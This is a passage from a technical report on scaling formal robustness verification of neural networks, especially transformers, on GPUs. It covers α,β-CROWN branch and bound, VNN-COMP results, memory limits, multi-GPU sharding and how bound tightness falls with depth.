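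This procedure suits a GPU because the subproblems are independent and use the same weights. α,β-CROWN stacks as many as fit in GPU memory and bounds them all at once. Ten rounds of splitting can produce 1,024 subproblems, and twenty rounds about a million. α,β-CROWN also reuses the ranges from its first analysis. After a split, it changes only the range of the split neuron, as Shi, Jin and colleagues explain. Each subproblem then needs only one backward pass from the output, with one row of coefficients for each rival class, whereas the first analysis needed a row for nearly every neuron.

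### Compared with linear programs on a CPU

Many older verifiers give each subproblem to a linear-programming solver, usually on a CPU. The linear program has a variable for each neuron and inequalities for the relaxations and splits. The solver finds the best bound this program allows, but it becomes slow on large networks and normally handles one subproblem at a time. Gradient descent on α and β may not reach the best bound, but every step gives valid bounds for a whole batch of subproblems.

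The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* give a rough measure of the difference. The organisers ran all tools on rented machines of equal cost. nnenum, which relies on linear programs, ran on a machine with 64 virtual CPU cores, and α,β-CROWN ran on one with an NVIDIA A10G GPU. A case counts as settled if the tool finds a proof or a valid counterexample:

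| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | nnenum | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 183 | 186 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 87 | 150 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 52 | 99 |

The two tools perform about equally well on the small networks, but nnenum settles only a little over half of the cases on the larger ones. They also differ in how they split problems and search for counterexamples, so linear programming may explain only part of the gap.

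LeCates and Wu measured the effect of the GPU alone by running auto_LiRPA with the same settings on 40 CPU cores and on an A100, allowing 300 seconds per analysis. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, auto_LiRPA finished 100 of 200 analyses on the CPU and all 200 on the GPU. But on the small collision-avoidance networks, it took 13 seconds on the GPU and only 6 on the CPU, probably because starting the GPU software takes longer than computing the bounds.

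### GPUPoly and Luna

auto_LiRPA's speed depends largely on PyTorch's general-purpose kernels. GPUPoly, which Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) present in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, uses custom GPU algorithms instead, as Faith does. The main difference from Faith is that GPUPoly exploits sparsity, meaning that most of the coefficients are zero. In a convolutional network, a neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so its row of coefficients is zero everywhere else. GPUPoly proved the robustness of a residual network with 34 layers and a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

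GPUPoly could not reach that speed with dense matrices. A million neurons in 34 layers is about 29,400 per layer, and a full coefficient matrix between two such layers would have 865 million entries, or 3.5 gigabytes. By the operation count given earlier for CROWN, bounding a dense network of this shape would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 25 minutes even at the peak single-precision speed of an A100. GPUPoly must avoid almost all of this work by skipping zeros and perhaps also neurons whose ranges do not cross zero.

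Transformers have less of this sparsity. Their feed-forward weight matrices are dense, and from the second layer on, every neuron depends on the whole input. GPUPoly's result is therefore a poor guide to how fast a million-neuron transformer could be verified.

To run faster, Luna implements α-CROWN in C++ instead of Python, using the numerical library that underlies PyTorch. On an A100, LeCates and Wu found it roughly two to three times as fast as auto_LiRPA on most of the 11 benchmarks they tested, with bounds of nearly the same width. On the largest image classifiers, Luna took 13 seconds on average, compared with 25 for auto_LiRPA.

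Part of this gain comes from a faster start. auto_LiRPA averaged at least 7.7 seconds on every benchmark, even those with tiny networks, while Luna averaged as little as 2.3. If these minimum times are mostly start-up, subtracting them leaves about 11 seconds for Luna and 18 for auto_LiRPA on the image classifiers. Branch and bound starts the program once and then computes many bounds, so replacing auto_LiRPA with Luna in a full verifier would probably save less than the total times suggest. Luna also cannot yet be used for transformers, because its list of supported operations does not include softmax, exponentials or products of two uncertain numbers.

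### Branching inside attention

Early branch-and-bound verifiers split only ReLUs. Shi, Jin and colleagues built GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, to split the input of any nonlinear operation, including the products and softmax in attention.

For a product, the verifier splits the range of one factor. In the earlier example with q in [−1, 1] and k in [0, 2], splitting q at zero reduces the largest error of a plane from 4 to 2 in each half. One split can also tighten the bounds on many products, because attention multiplies each query entry by a key entry from every position. In a 16-patch image, splitting one query entry tightens the bounds on 16 products. GenBaB therefore chooses a neuron to split rather than an operation, and counts the benefit for all operations that use that neuron.

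For softmax, the verifier can narrow the range of an attention score. In the earlier example, a sentence with two positions had one score fixed at 0 and the other, s, between −1 and 1. Repeating the same steps for each half of the range gives these bounds on the attention weight:

| Range of s | Bounds on the weight | True range |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.006 to 2.69 | 0.269 to 0.731 |
| −1 to 0 | 0.215 to 0.697 | 0.269 to 0.5 |
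| 0 to 1 | 0.380 to 1.29 | 0.5 to 0.731 |

One split removes most of the error, although the upper bound for positive s is still above 1. More splits would tighten the bounds further, but some error would always remain because an exponential, unlike a ReLU, never becomes exactly linear.

Exponentials and products have no obvious splitting point like a ReLU's zero. GenBaB picks the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines across the two parts. For the exponential on [−1, 1], with the lines used earlier in this report, that point is about 0.16. It lies to the right of the middle because the curve bends more sharply there. Searching for the best point during verification would take too long, so GenBaB computes a table in advance for many ranges and looks up the closest entry. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer and is needed only once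 per model.

The choice of point often makes little difference. For the exponential above, splitting at 0.16 instead of 0 reduces the area by about 8 percent. In tests on networks without attention, optimised points added at most a few proofs on many models, but on one network with GeLU, a smooth activation function, they raised the number of proofs from 74 to 82 out of 100.

**Which neuron to split** matters much more. The verifier cannot try every neuron, because each trial would need a new backward pass, so GenBaB estimates the result of each split. During the first analysis, it saves linear bounds for each neuron in terms of the network's input. To assess a split, it recomputes the relaxations of only the operations directly after that neuron, then uses the saved bounds to skip the rest of the backward pass. An older method for ReLU networks also stops early, but it discards the remaining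 linear terms instead of carrying them to the input. On a small network with sine activations, GenBaB proved 56 of 100 cases with the new estimate and 9 with a generalised version of the older one. Both versions split ranges in the middle.

### How much branching helps on vision transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision transformers with one or two layers and three or six attention heads. The models classified CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide and high and belong to ten classes. Every colour value could change by up to 1/255 of its full range. The researchers left out cases that plain CROWN could already prove and cases for which an attack found a counterexample. They kept at most 100 of the rest for each model and allowed 300 seconds per case. The numbers of proofs were:

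| Model | Cases | Tuned bounds, no branching | Branching on ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| Total | 300 | 22 | 235 | 242 |

Branching settled 220 cases that tuned bounds alone did not. Of these, 213 needed only splits at ReLUs, so splitting products and softmax added just 7. GenBaB's more general branching mattered much more for networks without ReLUs, such as the sine network above.

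This may be because the perturbations are small. When a ReLU's input range crosses zero, its relaxation error shrinks only in proportion to the width of the range, while the errors for products and exponentials shrink with the square of the width. Splitting inside attention could therefore help more with larger perturbations, such as changing several words in a sentence, but the vision tests do not cover that case.

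DeepT proved 2 of the 300 cases. The cases include only problems that plain CROWN failed to solve, so they don't show how the methods rank on easier ones. The result does suggest that DeepT's zonotopes rarely succeed where plain linear bounds fail, at least on image models of this kind.

### Shrinking the problem between splits

The number of subproblems can double with every round, so eliminating some early saves a lot of time. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), another addition to α,β-CROWN, does this using linear bounds the verifier has already computed.

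Suppose that x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and the verifier has found that the margin is at least 2x₁ + x₂ + 1. The property holds wherever this expression is positive, so only inputs with 2x₁ + x₂ + 1 ≤ 0 still need checking. Since x₂ is at least −1, these inputs must have x₁ ≤ 0. The verifier can therefore clip the range of x₁ to [−1, 0], which halves the box, and compute tighter bounds on what remains. Clipping takes only simple arithmetic for each coordinate. *Clip-and-Verify* handles such constraints with a specialized GPU procedure and no external solver. It also uses linear constraints to tighten the ranges of neurons inside the network.

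The α,β-CROWN team estimates that clipping can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on neural networks that prove the stability of a controller (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

These stability problems typically have only a few inputs. A transformer usually has far more, which makes clipping the input less effective. In the example, the lower bound on the margin over the whole box is −2. Moving x₁ across its range changes the expression by 4, enough to make it positive. Moving x₂ across its range changes it by only 2, which is not enough, so the range of x₂ stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, each of which usually contributes only a tiny part of the total. Clipping can then remove something only when the bound is already very close to zero.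 For transformers, tighter ranges inside the network are probably the more useful part of the method.

### Vision transformers at VNN-COMP

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a vision transformer benchmark for VNN-COMP in 2023, and the competition still used it in 2026. It consists of two models:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
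| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The team deliberately made the models shallow and narrow, with between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so that tools could verify them. By comparison, a single feed-forward block in the 2020 text models of Shi, Zhang and colleagues has about 262,000 weights. The smaller models also use batch normalisation in place of the usual normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so it is linear.

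The benchmark has 100 cases for each model, with a limit of 100 seconds per case and perturbations of up to 1/255. As in the GenBaB tests, the team removed cases that were easy to prove and cases with known counterexamples. The VNN-COMP 2026 results were:

| Tool | Cases proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

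ACT's perfect score needs independent confirmation. The competition accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, and almost no counterexamples in this benchmark are easy to find. A faulty tool that reported every property as proved could therefore also score 200. The benchmark's creators warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may use a much better method for transformers, but its other results give little sign of one. It finished tenth of 13 overall, settled 49 of 200 cases on a benchmark of convolutional image classifiers, and received ten penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

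Leaving ACT aside, α,β-CROWN was the strongest tool, but transformers were among its harder problems. It settled 94 percent of all cases in the main track and 62 percent of the transformer cases. NeuralSAT also gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA but proved only about half as many transformer cases, so the difference must come largely from how the two tools tune the bounds and search for proofs. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, proved none of the transformer cases, though it ran on a CPU.

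Vibecheck came second overall, and also second on transformers if ACT is excluded. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, tuned slopes and a GPU branch-and-bound solver. Its result suggests that reimplementing these methods no longer takes years, which may make specialised transformer verifiers easier to build.

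Another benchmark, which checks image generators for a driving task, includes larger networks with transformer parts. Its networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 cases. These networks have only five varying inputs, compared with 3,072 in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, so a verifier can make progress by splitting the input ranges directly. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify.

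The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, tests a small classifier that runs on a transformer's output, not the transformer itself. The transformer converts each sentence into a vector, which is then reduced to 30 numbers. The classifier takes these numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers a box around the vectors of reworded sentences, so it does not apply to a new rewording whose vector falls outside the box.

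## What runs out first, and do more GPUs help?

Memory usually runs out first when a verifier moves to a larger transformer. Coefficient matrices take up most of it in a single bound computation. In branch and bound, slope parameters take up most of it, because each subproblem has its own set of these tunable numbers. The network's weights usually need far less memory than either. Extra GPUs can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the verifier divides among them.

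### How the coefficients grow

Take a layer that outputs a vector of width d for each of n tokens, and suppose that k tokens of the input may change. The lower bound on each of the layer's nd outputs has kd coefficients, one for every number that may vary, so the coefficient matrix has nkd² entries. The upper bounds need a second matrix of the same size. At four bytes per entry, one matrix takes:

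| Tokens (n) | Width (d) | Tokens that may change (k) | Entries | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 128 | 1 | 409,600 | 1.6 MB |
| 25 | 128 | 25 | 10 million | 41 MB |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 1 | 34 billion | 137 GB |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 70 trillion | 281 TB |

The first row is about the size of the SST problems on which Feng and colleagues tested Faith. The last two rows describe one layer of a language model with several billion parameters, reading a few pages of text. Inference stores 8.4 million numbers at that point, or 34 MB. The larger version of the A100 has 80 GB of memory, too little for even the lower bounds for one changed token.

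A model has the same number of weights however long the text is. A square weight matrix has d² entries, and the coefficient matrix is n times that size if one token may change and n² times that size if all of them may. A 32-layer model of width 4,096 has roughly 26 GB of weights in total. In the third row, the lower bounds for one layer need about five times as much memory.

A backward pass can need even more memory than the table suggests. According to *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), CROWN's memory use grows with the largest product of two layers' neuron counts, because the pass links every neuron it bounds to the neurons of each earlier layer. Once the pass goes back through attention, each row has entries for all 2,048 tokens, even if only one of them may change in the input. The matrix then stays at 281 TB until the pass reaches the input. That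 paper's remedy is to stop the pass after a few layers and substitute linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. The mixed scheme of Shi and colleagues does much the same at attention layers.

Computing even interval bounds can run out of memory in attention. The attention scores in the large example are sums of products, 17 billion in total, and storing one bound for each product would take 69 GB. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* include an "economic" setting that computes interval bounds on such sums without listing every product.

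Storing coefficients as 16-bit numbers would halve every figure in the table, but the larger rounding errors could invalidate the proof. GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, keeps its proofs valid by computing with an interval for each coefficient to cover rounding errors, which takes two numbers instead of one.

### Computing fewer rows at a time

The rows of a coefficient matrix are independent, so a verifier can process them in groups. It takes one group back to the input, keeps only the resulting ranges, and frees the coefficients before starting on the next group. Scepter does this automatically. Singh and colleagues proved that grouping leaves the bounds unchanged in exact arithmetic, as long as every operation applied to a group treats its rows independently. These operations have to include concretisation, because stopping earlier would mean storing the large matrices.

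On an 80 GB A100, Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, an image classifier with 2.9 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. The largest network any other DeepPoly program finished had 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. Grouping only partly explains Scepter's larger reach, since Scepter also stores convolution coefficients compactly. On the networks that both auto_LiRPA and Scepter could finish, auto_LiRPA's peak memory use was only 1.4 times Scepter's.

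Simpler versions of grouping are already in use. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which gives guarantees about removing a skill from a network, computes its CROWN bounds in chunks to avoid running out of memory. MathWorks includes a chunk size setting in its MATLAB options for α,β-CROWN. The default is 10⁹, so in practice the verifier processes a whole layer at once unless the user sets a lower value.

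Processing the rows in groups lets them fit in memory, but time then becomes the limit. In the large example, a row in the middle of a backward pass takes 34 MB, so an 80 GB card holds at most about 2,400 of the 8.4 million rows at once, and the verifier would need more than 3,500 groups. Taking all the rows back through a single 4,096 × 4,096 projection requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications and as many additions. This would take more than eight hours at the A100's peak single-precision speed, and a full analysis repeats it for every weight matrix and every layer where a pass starts.

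Leaving rows out saves both time and memory. LeCates and Wu's Luna first computes interval bounds, then runs backward passes only for neurons whose range crosses zero, because a ReLU is linear on any other range. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses the same fact to build a smaller network for each property, with an average reduction of 10.6 times. Both ideas should work for the ReLUs in a transformer's feed-forward blocks, but they don't help with queries, keys and attention scores, because the verifier always needs their ranges.

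The zeros in a coefficient matrix are another possible saving, but ordinary sparse formats exploit them poorly. Some record the position of each nonzero entry, and others require all blocks to be the same size. Singh and colleagues designed Neuton's format around blocks that match the network's layers and can differ in size. For example, a ReLU's block stores only its diagonal.

Between attention layers, where each token depends only on itself, a matrix for 2,048 tokens is nonzero only in 2,048 blocks of 4,096 × 4,096 entries. Storing only those blocks takes 137 GB instead of 281 TB. The first attention layer that the backward pass reaches fills in the zeros, so this saving doesn't last through the whole model.

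### Dividing the neurons between two GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin added two methods from large-model training to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN. They tested both on pairs of A40 GPUs.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected a third method, which gives each GPU a consecutive group of layers. In training, a batch of data moves from one GPU to the next while other batches keep the remaining GPUs busy. A backward pass for bounds, however, has to go through every earlier layer, and a new pass starts at each layer that needs ranges. They argue that the GPUs would have to keep sending each other full weight matrices, which would cancel the benefit of storing them separately. The GPUs could send the coefficients instead, but in a transformer these are larger than the weights. Sending coefficients might work better in branch and bound, where a pass has only a few rows per subproblem.

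Tensor parallelism, the first method they did adopt, divides the neurons of a layer among the GPUs. Take the earlier example z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. One GPU holds the weights of y₁ and the other those of y₂. For the upper bound, each GPU multiplies its coefficient by the slope 1/2 and then by its weights. The first gets x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1 and the second gets x₁/2 − x₂/2 + 1. Adding these gives x₁ + 2, the same bound as on one GPU. Only the addition requires communication, and each GPU stores half of the weights and coefficients for the middle layer.

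The memory test used a network with 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. Its weights take about 4 GB. For a batch of 2,048 inputs, peak memory fell by almost half, from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two.

Deeper networks exposed a serious weakness. To choose lines for its ReLUs, each GPU needs their input ranges. Linear bounds on these inputs would require further backward passes, with communication at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore used interval bounds inside the divided parts of the network. This costs nothing in the first layer, but the error grows quickly after that. They measured it on digit classifiers from VNN-COMP with 256 neurons per layer, which they divided in pairs of layers:

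| Network | Divided pairs | Largest change in a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 1 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 5.6 |
| 6 layers | 3 | 792 |

All the bounds were still sound, but a classifier's scores rarely differ by hundreds, so the verifier could prove almost nothing about the six-layer network this way. The method would probably do badly on a transformer too, because a transformer's feed-forward blocks are pairs of this kind, and interval bounds certified almost nothing on the three-layer transformers of Shi and colleagues. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think that linear bounds with carefully scheduled communication could recover most of the lost precision, but they did not build this.

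### Dividing only the weights

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), gives each GPU a part of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange their parts so that each has the complete matrix, which they delete as soon as the layer is done. Each GPU therefore does the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, and in all eight test cases the bounds were identical to the last bit. Adding FSDP took about 100 lines of code, compared with about 500 for tensor parallelism.

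On wide, fully connected networks, peak memory with CROWN fell by about a third or slightly more:

| Width | Layers | One GPU | Each of two GPUs | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

For widths of 1,024 or less the saving was negligible.

Dividing the weights cannot account for most of these savings. The eight-layer network has at most 0.54 GB of weights, so storing only half of them saves at most 0.27 GB, but peak memory fell by 6.5 GB. On one GPU, the program had already allocated 9.7 GB before computing any bounds, about 18 times the size of the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to fragmented memory and to extra buffers that auto_LiRPA creates while preparing the network, both of which their method partly avoids. Their formula, which includes only weights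 and coefficients, predicts savings of 12 to 21 percent for four layers. Better memory management on a single GPU might therefore achieve much of the measured saving.

The same formula suggests that FSDP would save very little memory on transformers. The formula assumes a fully connected network, where a coefficient matrix is the same size as a weight matrix, but in a transformer with n tokens a coefficient matrix is at least n times as large. Suppose a model has four weight matrices and the verifier holds two coefficient matrices at a time. With 25 tokens, one of which may change, a single GPU stores the equivalent of 4 + 2 × 25 = 54 weight matrices. With FSDP on two GPUs, each would store 2 + 1 + 50 = 53, where the 2 is half the weights and the 1 is the complete weight matrix in use. That saves about 2 percent, and with 2,048 tokens the saving falls to about 0.02 percent. Adding more GPUs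 doesn't change this much, because each one still holds all the coefficients.

### Slope parameters fill the memory in branch and bound

To measure memory use in branch and bound, Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of it on the six-layer digit classifier, which has about 1.5 MB of weights:

| Subproblems per batch | Subproblems in total | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
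| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

Dividing the weights slightly increased memory use, because the exchange takes about 4 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute about 1.5 GB of the larger peak to slopes, which take up a thousand times as much memory as the weights. They call the slopes the true bottleneck for this kind of verification.

The 1.5 GB probably includes more than the slopes, since the table's figures cover all allocated memory. With six layers of 256 neurons, one slope per neuron for each of 4,096 subproblems would take only 25 MB. A neuron has several slopes, because the verifier keeps separate ones for each requirement on the output, but 1.5 GB would hold about 60 numbers per neuron for every subproblem. Gradient descent also needs a derivative for every slope, and Adam, auto_LiRPA's default optimiser, keeps two running averages for each.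 PyTorch normally stores intermediate coefficients too, because it needs them to compute the derivatives. Whatever their exact shares, all of these grow with the number of subproblems, and none shrink when the verifier divides the weights.

Convolutional image classifiers gave a similar result. On a residual network with about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, peak memory rose from 4,611 MB on one GPU to 4,642 MB on each of two. The verifier proved the property for this network by tuning slopes alone, before any splitting. On a medium-sized residual network, memory fell by 3 percent.

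The figures above come from runs with a setting that makes both versions do the same work. Vorobyov and Ilyushin added it after an early comparison seemed to show a 27-fold advantage for FSDP. They traced the apparent advantage to the single-GPU program, which enlarged its batches automatically and so processed a different workload.

Tuning slopes had already caused memory problems on single GPUs. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* reports results on a large network only for CROWN, which doesn't tune slopes, because α-CROWN ran out of memory.

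### Ways to store less

Sharing slopes is the simplest way to reduce their number. When a verifier also tunes the ranges of neurons inside the network, each of those neurons can have its own slopes for every earlier ReLU. In a two-layer text model with 16,384 feed-forward neurons per layer, the size that Shi and colleagues' models reach on a 32-word sentence, the second layer's neurons would need 268 million slopes for the first layer's ReLUs. Storing them would take 1.1 GB for the lower bounds alone. auto_LiRPA has an option that lets all neurons in a layer share one set, which would cut this to 16,384 slopes. The documentation describes the resulting bounds as slightly looser. By default, the library tunes only the bounds of the last layer, which also avoids the problem.

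*Certified Mechanistic Edits* switches off derivatives while it computes its bounds, so PyTorch can free each coefficient matrix immediately after use, but the slopes can't be tuned at the same time. Training software can handle such cases by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when the derivatives need them, which saves memory but takes more computation. This should work well for coefficient matrices, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not try it. It would not reduce the memory taken by the slopes themselves, which must be kept from one step of gradient descent to the next.

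A verifier can also store less about each waiting subproblem. The zonotope-based verifier in *Out of the Shadows* (2025) keeps only a lower and an upper bound per dimension, then builds a new zonotope when it processes the subproblem. This loses some information about how the dimensions depend on each other. The method also shrinks each subproblem's input region before splitting it further, which keeps the queue shorter. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 651, with the same share of cases solved. The average time stayed about the same because each round took longer.

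### The vision transformer run

Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran FSDP on the two-layer vision transformer from VNN-COMP, which has roughly 75,000 parameters (0.3 MB). They describe this as the first confirmed correct run of a transformer in α,β-CROWN with FSDP.

It needed three fixes first. auto_LiRPA records a network's operations by running it once on a single input, so some of the recorded array shapes apply only to a batch of one. Branch and bound uses larger batches, which caused errors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin changed the reshaping operation to use the actual batch size, except where the network merges the batch with the token positions. They made similar corrections to the operations that join arrays and create constant arrays. The errors came from batching, so the fixes could also be useful on a single GPU.

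After that, the verifier completed ten rounds with 78 subproblems and produced exactly the same bounds as on one GPU. Memory use peaked at 1.02 GB on each GPU. Halving 0.3 MB of weights saves only 0.15 MB, so the second GPU made practically no difference to memory. The run shows that the method works on attention layers, but it doesn't make a larger transformer feasible to verify. Vorobyov and Ilyushin do not say whether the run ended in a proof.

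A gigabyte is a lot of memory for the transformer's 78 subproblems. Even if all of them had been in memory together, each would have taken about 13 MB. The digit classifier needed only about 0.37 MB for each additional subproblem, judging by the difference in memory use between its two batch sizes. The transformer's peak may have come from the initial analysis, which computes ranges throughout the network.

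None of these experiments shows that two GPUs verify networks faster than one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report no running times, never used more than two GPUs, and tested mostly fully connected networks. With FSDP, both GPUs seem to have repeated the whole computation, since each needed as much memory for the subproblems as a GPU working alone. They also had to exchange weights, so two GPUs were probably slower than one.

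### Dividing the work instead

Dividing the subproblems among GPUs is more promising. The subproblems are independent, so each GPU could keep a full copy of the weights and work on its own share. For the digit classifier, the memory measurements fit a fixed amount of about 22 MB plus 0.37 MB per subproblem. Splitting 4,096 subproblems evenly between two GPUs would therefore take about 780 MB on each, instead of 1,537 MB on one, and could nearly halve the time per round. The GPUs would have to exchange subproblems occasionally, since one may run out of work before the other. Vorobyov and Ilyushin mention earlier work on dividing the search this way and list a version of it as a next step for speed. They object that each GPU must still store all the weights, but in their own branch-and-bound test the weights took less than 0.1 percent of the memory.

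Dividing subproblems among GPUs does not help if a single subproblem is too large for one GPU, as it would be in the 2,048-token example. In that case, each GPU could take different rows of the coefficient matrix. Scepter already processes groups of rows independently on one GPU, so processing them on several should give the same bounds, apart from rounding. The GPUs would only have to share the finished ranges after each layer. If the work divided evenly among 64 A100s, the eight hours for one projection would become about eight minutes.

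## How tight are the bounds, and what does a tighter bound cost?

More GPUs let a verifier finish larger computations, but they don't tighten the bounds. One way to measure looseness is to compare the certified radius with an upper limit on the true radius. Shi and colleagues used the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction as this limit, and they found that word by trying the whole vocabulary.

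### How the bounds loosen with depth

The averages for one changed word and Euclidean distance were:

| Layers | SST: certified | SST: limit | SST: share | Yelp: certified | Yelp: limit | Yelp: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.658 | 69% | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.628 | 50% | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.590 | 29% | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

These results date from 2020 and cover ten sentences per model. The limit hardly changes as the model gets deeper, so the verifier probably causes most of the fall in the share. Shi and colleagues note that the limits were about ten times the certified radii in earlier work on simpler feed-forward networks.

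The true radius may be well below the limit, because points in the ball that aren't word embeddings can also flip the prediction. This matters most for p = 1, where the method certified only 30, 24 and 13 percent of the limit on SST. In the one-layer model, the nearest flipping word was 8.8 away with p = 1 and 0.66 away with p = 2, a ratio of about 13. For vectors of 256 entries, this ratio is 1 if only one entry changes and 16 if all entries change equally, so real words differ in nearly every entry. The worst change in a p = 1 ball tends to be concentrated in a few entries, a kind of change the vocabulary search never tests.

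When two words may change at once, the certified radius for each is about half as large as when only one may change. The two-word radii were 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 on SST sentences of up to 16 words.

Interval bounds loosened much faster than linear bounds as layers were added. Their average radius fell from about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with one layer to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with three, shrinking by a factor of between 300 and 1,400 with each added layer. With linear bounds, the radius shrank by a factor of between 1.4 and 3.2 per layer.

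Errors compound because each relaxation depends on ranges computed in earlier layers. A loose range in the first layer loosens the planes and lines in the second, which widens the ranges there. In a simplified model, each layer keeps the true width of a range unchanged, but its relaxations add an error equal to the square of the width. A range of width 0.1 grows to 0.11, 0.122 and 0.137 over three layers, while a range of width 1 grows to 2, 6 and 42. If the final width must be at most 1 for the proof to succeed, the starting width can be at most 0.62 for one layer, 0.43 for two and 0.33 for three. The weights in real layers also stretch the ranges, so the allowed starting width can shrink faster with depth.

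All the radii above come from models whose normalisation doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the average certified radius was less than 0.2 percent of the limit in every test, even with one layer. The standard deviation depends on the square of each entry's distance from the mean. If the range of this distance includes zero, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens to many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation falls close to zero, although the entries can't all equal the mean at once. Dividing by a number that may be close to zero then gives very large upper bounds. Liu and colleagues also left out the division in the transformers they trained.

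### Mixing two planes around a product

Shi and colleagues use only one of the two equally good pairs of planes around a product. Liu and colleagues use both in a method they call BuFFeT. In the earlier case with q in [−1, 1] and k in [0, 2], the two lower planes are −k and 2q + k − 2. Their values at the corners are:

| q | k | Product | First plane, −k | Second plane, 2q + k − 2 | Halfway, q − 1 |
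|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Each plane is off by 4 at a corner where the other is exact, the first at (1, 2) and the second at (−1, 0). Taking the larger of the two planes at each point gives a bound that is exact at all four corners. But this bound has a crease where the planes meet, so it is not linear, and carrying both planes through the network would make the number of combinations grow exponentially.

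Liu and colleagues avoid this by writing the larger plane with a ReLU. For any numbers a and b, the larger one is a + ReLU(b − a), so here it is

−k + ReLU(2q + 2k − 2).

Replacing the ReLU by its lower line, which can have any slope α from 0 to 1, gives

qk ≥ −k + α(2q + 2k − 2).

Setting α = 0 gives the first plane, α = 1 gives the second, and α = 1/2 gives q − 1. GenBaB already tuned the same kind of mixture in 2024, but Liu and colleagues do not compare their method with it.

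BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based one chooses between α = 0 and α = 1 with CROWN's rule for ReLUs, which compares how far the ReLU's input can go below and above zero. Liu and colleagues' formula for this range combines the ranges of q and k and always simplifies to −w to w, where w is the product of their widths, so the rule would always produce a tie. The rule did change results in their tests, so the program probably computes the range from the linear bounds on q and k instead. Even then, products of queries and keys in the first layer would tie, because q and k are exact linear functions of the embeddings there. This fits the finding that the rule gained little or nothing on one-layer models.

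The other version tunes α for every product by gradient descent. It minimises log(1 + e^−m), where m is the lower bound on the margin, and stops as soon as m is positive. For a 32-word sentence, one layer of the trained models has about 524,000 products for the attention scores and the same number for the weighted sums of values. With separate slopes for the lower and upper planes, each layer has up to 2.1 million numbers to tune, more than its roughly 1.6 million weights.

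Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 140 tasks each. They used transformers with one, two, three and six layers and TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers, each trained once on SST and once on Yelp. One word could change, with p = 1. The largest gains over the baseline, the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues, were:

| Model | Rule-based version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, SST | about none | about none |
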